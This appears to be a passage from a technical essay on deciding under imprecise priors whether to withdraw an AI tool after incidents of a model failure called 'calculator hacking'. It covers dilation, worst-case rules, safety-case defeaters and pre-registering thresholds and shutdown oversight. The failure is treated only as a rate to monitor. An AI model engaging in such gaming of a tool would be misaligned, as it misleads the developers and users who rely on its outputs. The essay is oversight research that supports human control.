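Dilation can make free information harmful. Suppose ignoring a real failure causes a loss of 10 and investigating a flagged turn causes a loss of 6. Before the second grader's verdict, ignoring the turn has an expected loss of 5, so the developer ignores it. After either verdict, the worst-case expected loss from ignoring it is 10, so the developer investigates and loses 6. A developer who follows the worst-case rule would do better not to look at the verdict.

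Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, explains the general problem. An analyst with a single prior can find the best overall plan by waiting for the data and then choosing the best action under the posterior, but with a set of priors and the worst-case rule, a plan built this way can be worse than one chosen in advance. His simplest example uses a set containing every possible prior. The analyst learns nothing by updating it and so takes the same action whatever the data, although a plan that responded to the data would usually have a lower worst-case loss.

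In the grader example, the worst case after a confirmation is that every confirmed turn is a real failure, and the worst case after a rejection is that every rejected turn is one. These can't both be true, because only half of the flagged turns are failures. A developer who plans ahead takes this into account and ignores the flagged turn whatever the verdict, at an expected cost of 5.

Grünwald and Halpern describe the two approaches as games against an opponent who picks the distribution. If the opponent must pick before the data arrive, the developer should plan ahead. If the opponent can pick afterwards, the developer should update. The two approaches agree if the set meets a condition called rectangularity, which requires it to contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the data with any members' conclusions from each result. (This has nothing to do with the rectangle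 of prior guesses and strengths.)

The approaches also lead to different decisions about the browser tool. A developer who updates every prior and applies the worst-case rule withdraws the tool after six incidents. Calculated before the window begins, the worst-case expected loss of this plan is 5.04 per 100,000 later turns. The lowest worst-case expected loss, 5.00, comes from withdrawing the tool only after 35 incidents. The expected loss is already 5 under every prior with a guess of 5, and under some of these priors six incidents count as bad luck, so withdrawing early makes the worst case slightly worse.

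But the plan with the better worst case is hard to recommend. Its expected loss is 0.04 lower in the worst case but 0.23 higher under the weakest prior with the same guess, which gives the incidents the most weight. Augustin sees sound arguments for both approaches and doesn't choose between them. Here it is better to update the priors, but to compare the resulting plan with alternatives before release.

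### Wide bounds as a warning

The developer doesn't have to base the decision on the bounds. Walter and Coolen say their method may be useful just for showing that sources of information conflict. They don't think an analyst must use the resulting set of posteriors for every later inference. In their view, analysts may reconsider any part of a model, including the prior, after seeing the data.

For calculator hacking, this would mean treating the range from 4.1 to 25.0 as a reason to investigate the simulator, the search tool and the seven conversations. An investigation could reveal a faulty sampling pipeline, in which case the old forecast would deserve little weight. The developer would still need an interim rule for what to do with the tool until the investigation is finished.

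### Using the bounds in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI misuse for cyberattacks. The method breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are doubts about a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

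Bounds on a failure rate would fit this structure. Suppose a developer claims that the expected rate of calculator hacking is at most 20 per 100,000 turns, with the simulation as evidence. The seven incidents are a defeater. If the upper posterior mean were below 20, the developer could argue that the claim still holds. If the lower posterior mean were above 20, the claim would be false under every prior in the set. The bounds are 4.1 and 25.0, so the claim is unsupported, and the developer has to collect more evidence, change the system or weaken the claim.

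A safety case can also give a probability for each claim. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment with seven components and found that each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the whole fragment to reach 95%. This follows from 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95 if the components are independent. If one of the seven is the claim that the true rate of calculator hacking is at most 20, its probability runs from 32% to almost 100% across the set of priors. With the other six at 99.3%, the probability for the fragment then runs from 31% to 96%. An analyst who used only a prior that relies heavily on the simulation would see just the 96%.

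These figures warrant caution. The developers of Assurance 2.0 say that its absolute probabilities mean little and are mainly useful for comparisons. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative confidence methods favorably. A wide range still helps identify which claim needs work.

The wording also matters when executives make the final decision. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance that a harm will happen, because stating the chance that it won't happen can encourage risk-taking. The developer should therefore report "up to a 68% chance that the rate exceeds the tolerance" instead of "at least a 32% chance that it doesn't".

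### Registering the ranges before release

A developer who sets the ranges after seeing the seven incidents can choose the answer. A lowest strength of 0.5 is as easy to defend as 0.1, and a company that earns money from the tool has a reason to prefer 0.5. The developer could also raise the tolerance, reclassify an incident or wait for a quieter week.

The developer should therefore register these choices before release, in a dated document that outsiders can check:

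- what counts as a failure, and how graders will look for it
- the ranges for the prior guess and prior strength
- the tolerance and the decision rule
- how many turns graders will inspect, and when
- what happens to the feature while the bounds straddle the tolerance, and for how long

Walter and Coolen advise analysts who try out the ranges on imaginary data to check the inference that matters, which here is the decision. With the running example's ranges, the worst-case rule keeps the tool after five incidents and withdraws it after six. If that threshold seems too low or too high, the developer can change the ranges before anyone knows the actual count.

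A developer can still register ranges that suit it. Registering a lowest strength of 0.5 would raise the number of incidents needed for withdrawal from 6 to 12, and few readers would notice that from the ranges alone. The document should therefore state the threshold in incidents, and someone outside the company should review it. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers for safety cases because developers tend to reason towards the conclusion that their system is safe.

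A registered rule is also worthless if nobody follows it. In the hypothetical safety case that Barrett and colleagues use, one defeater is evidence that managers under pressure to keep a system online ignored the shutdown procedure. They suggest having an independent authority oversee the shutdown decision. The developer may still have good reasons to depart from the registered rule, for example if all seven incidents came from one broken search server. The developer should then publish the registered result alongside the revised one and explain the change.
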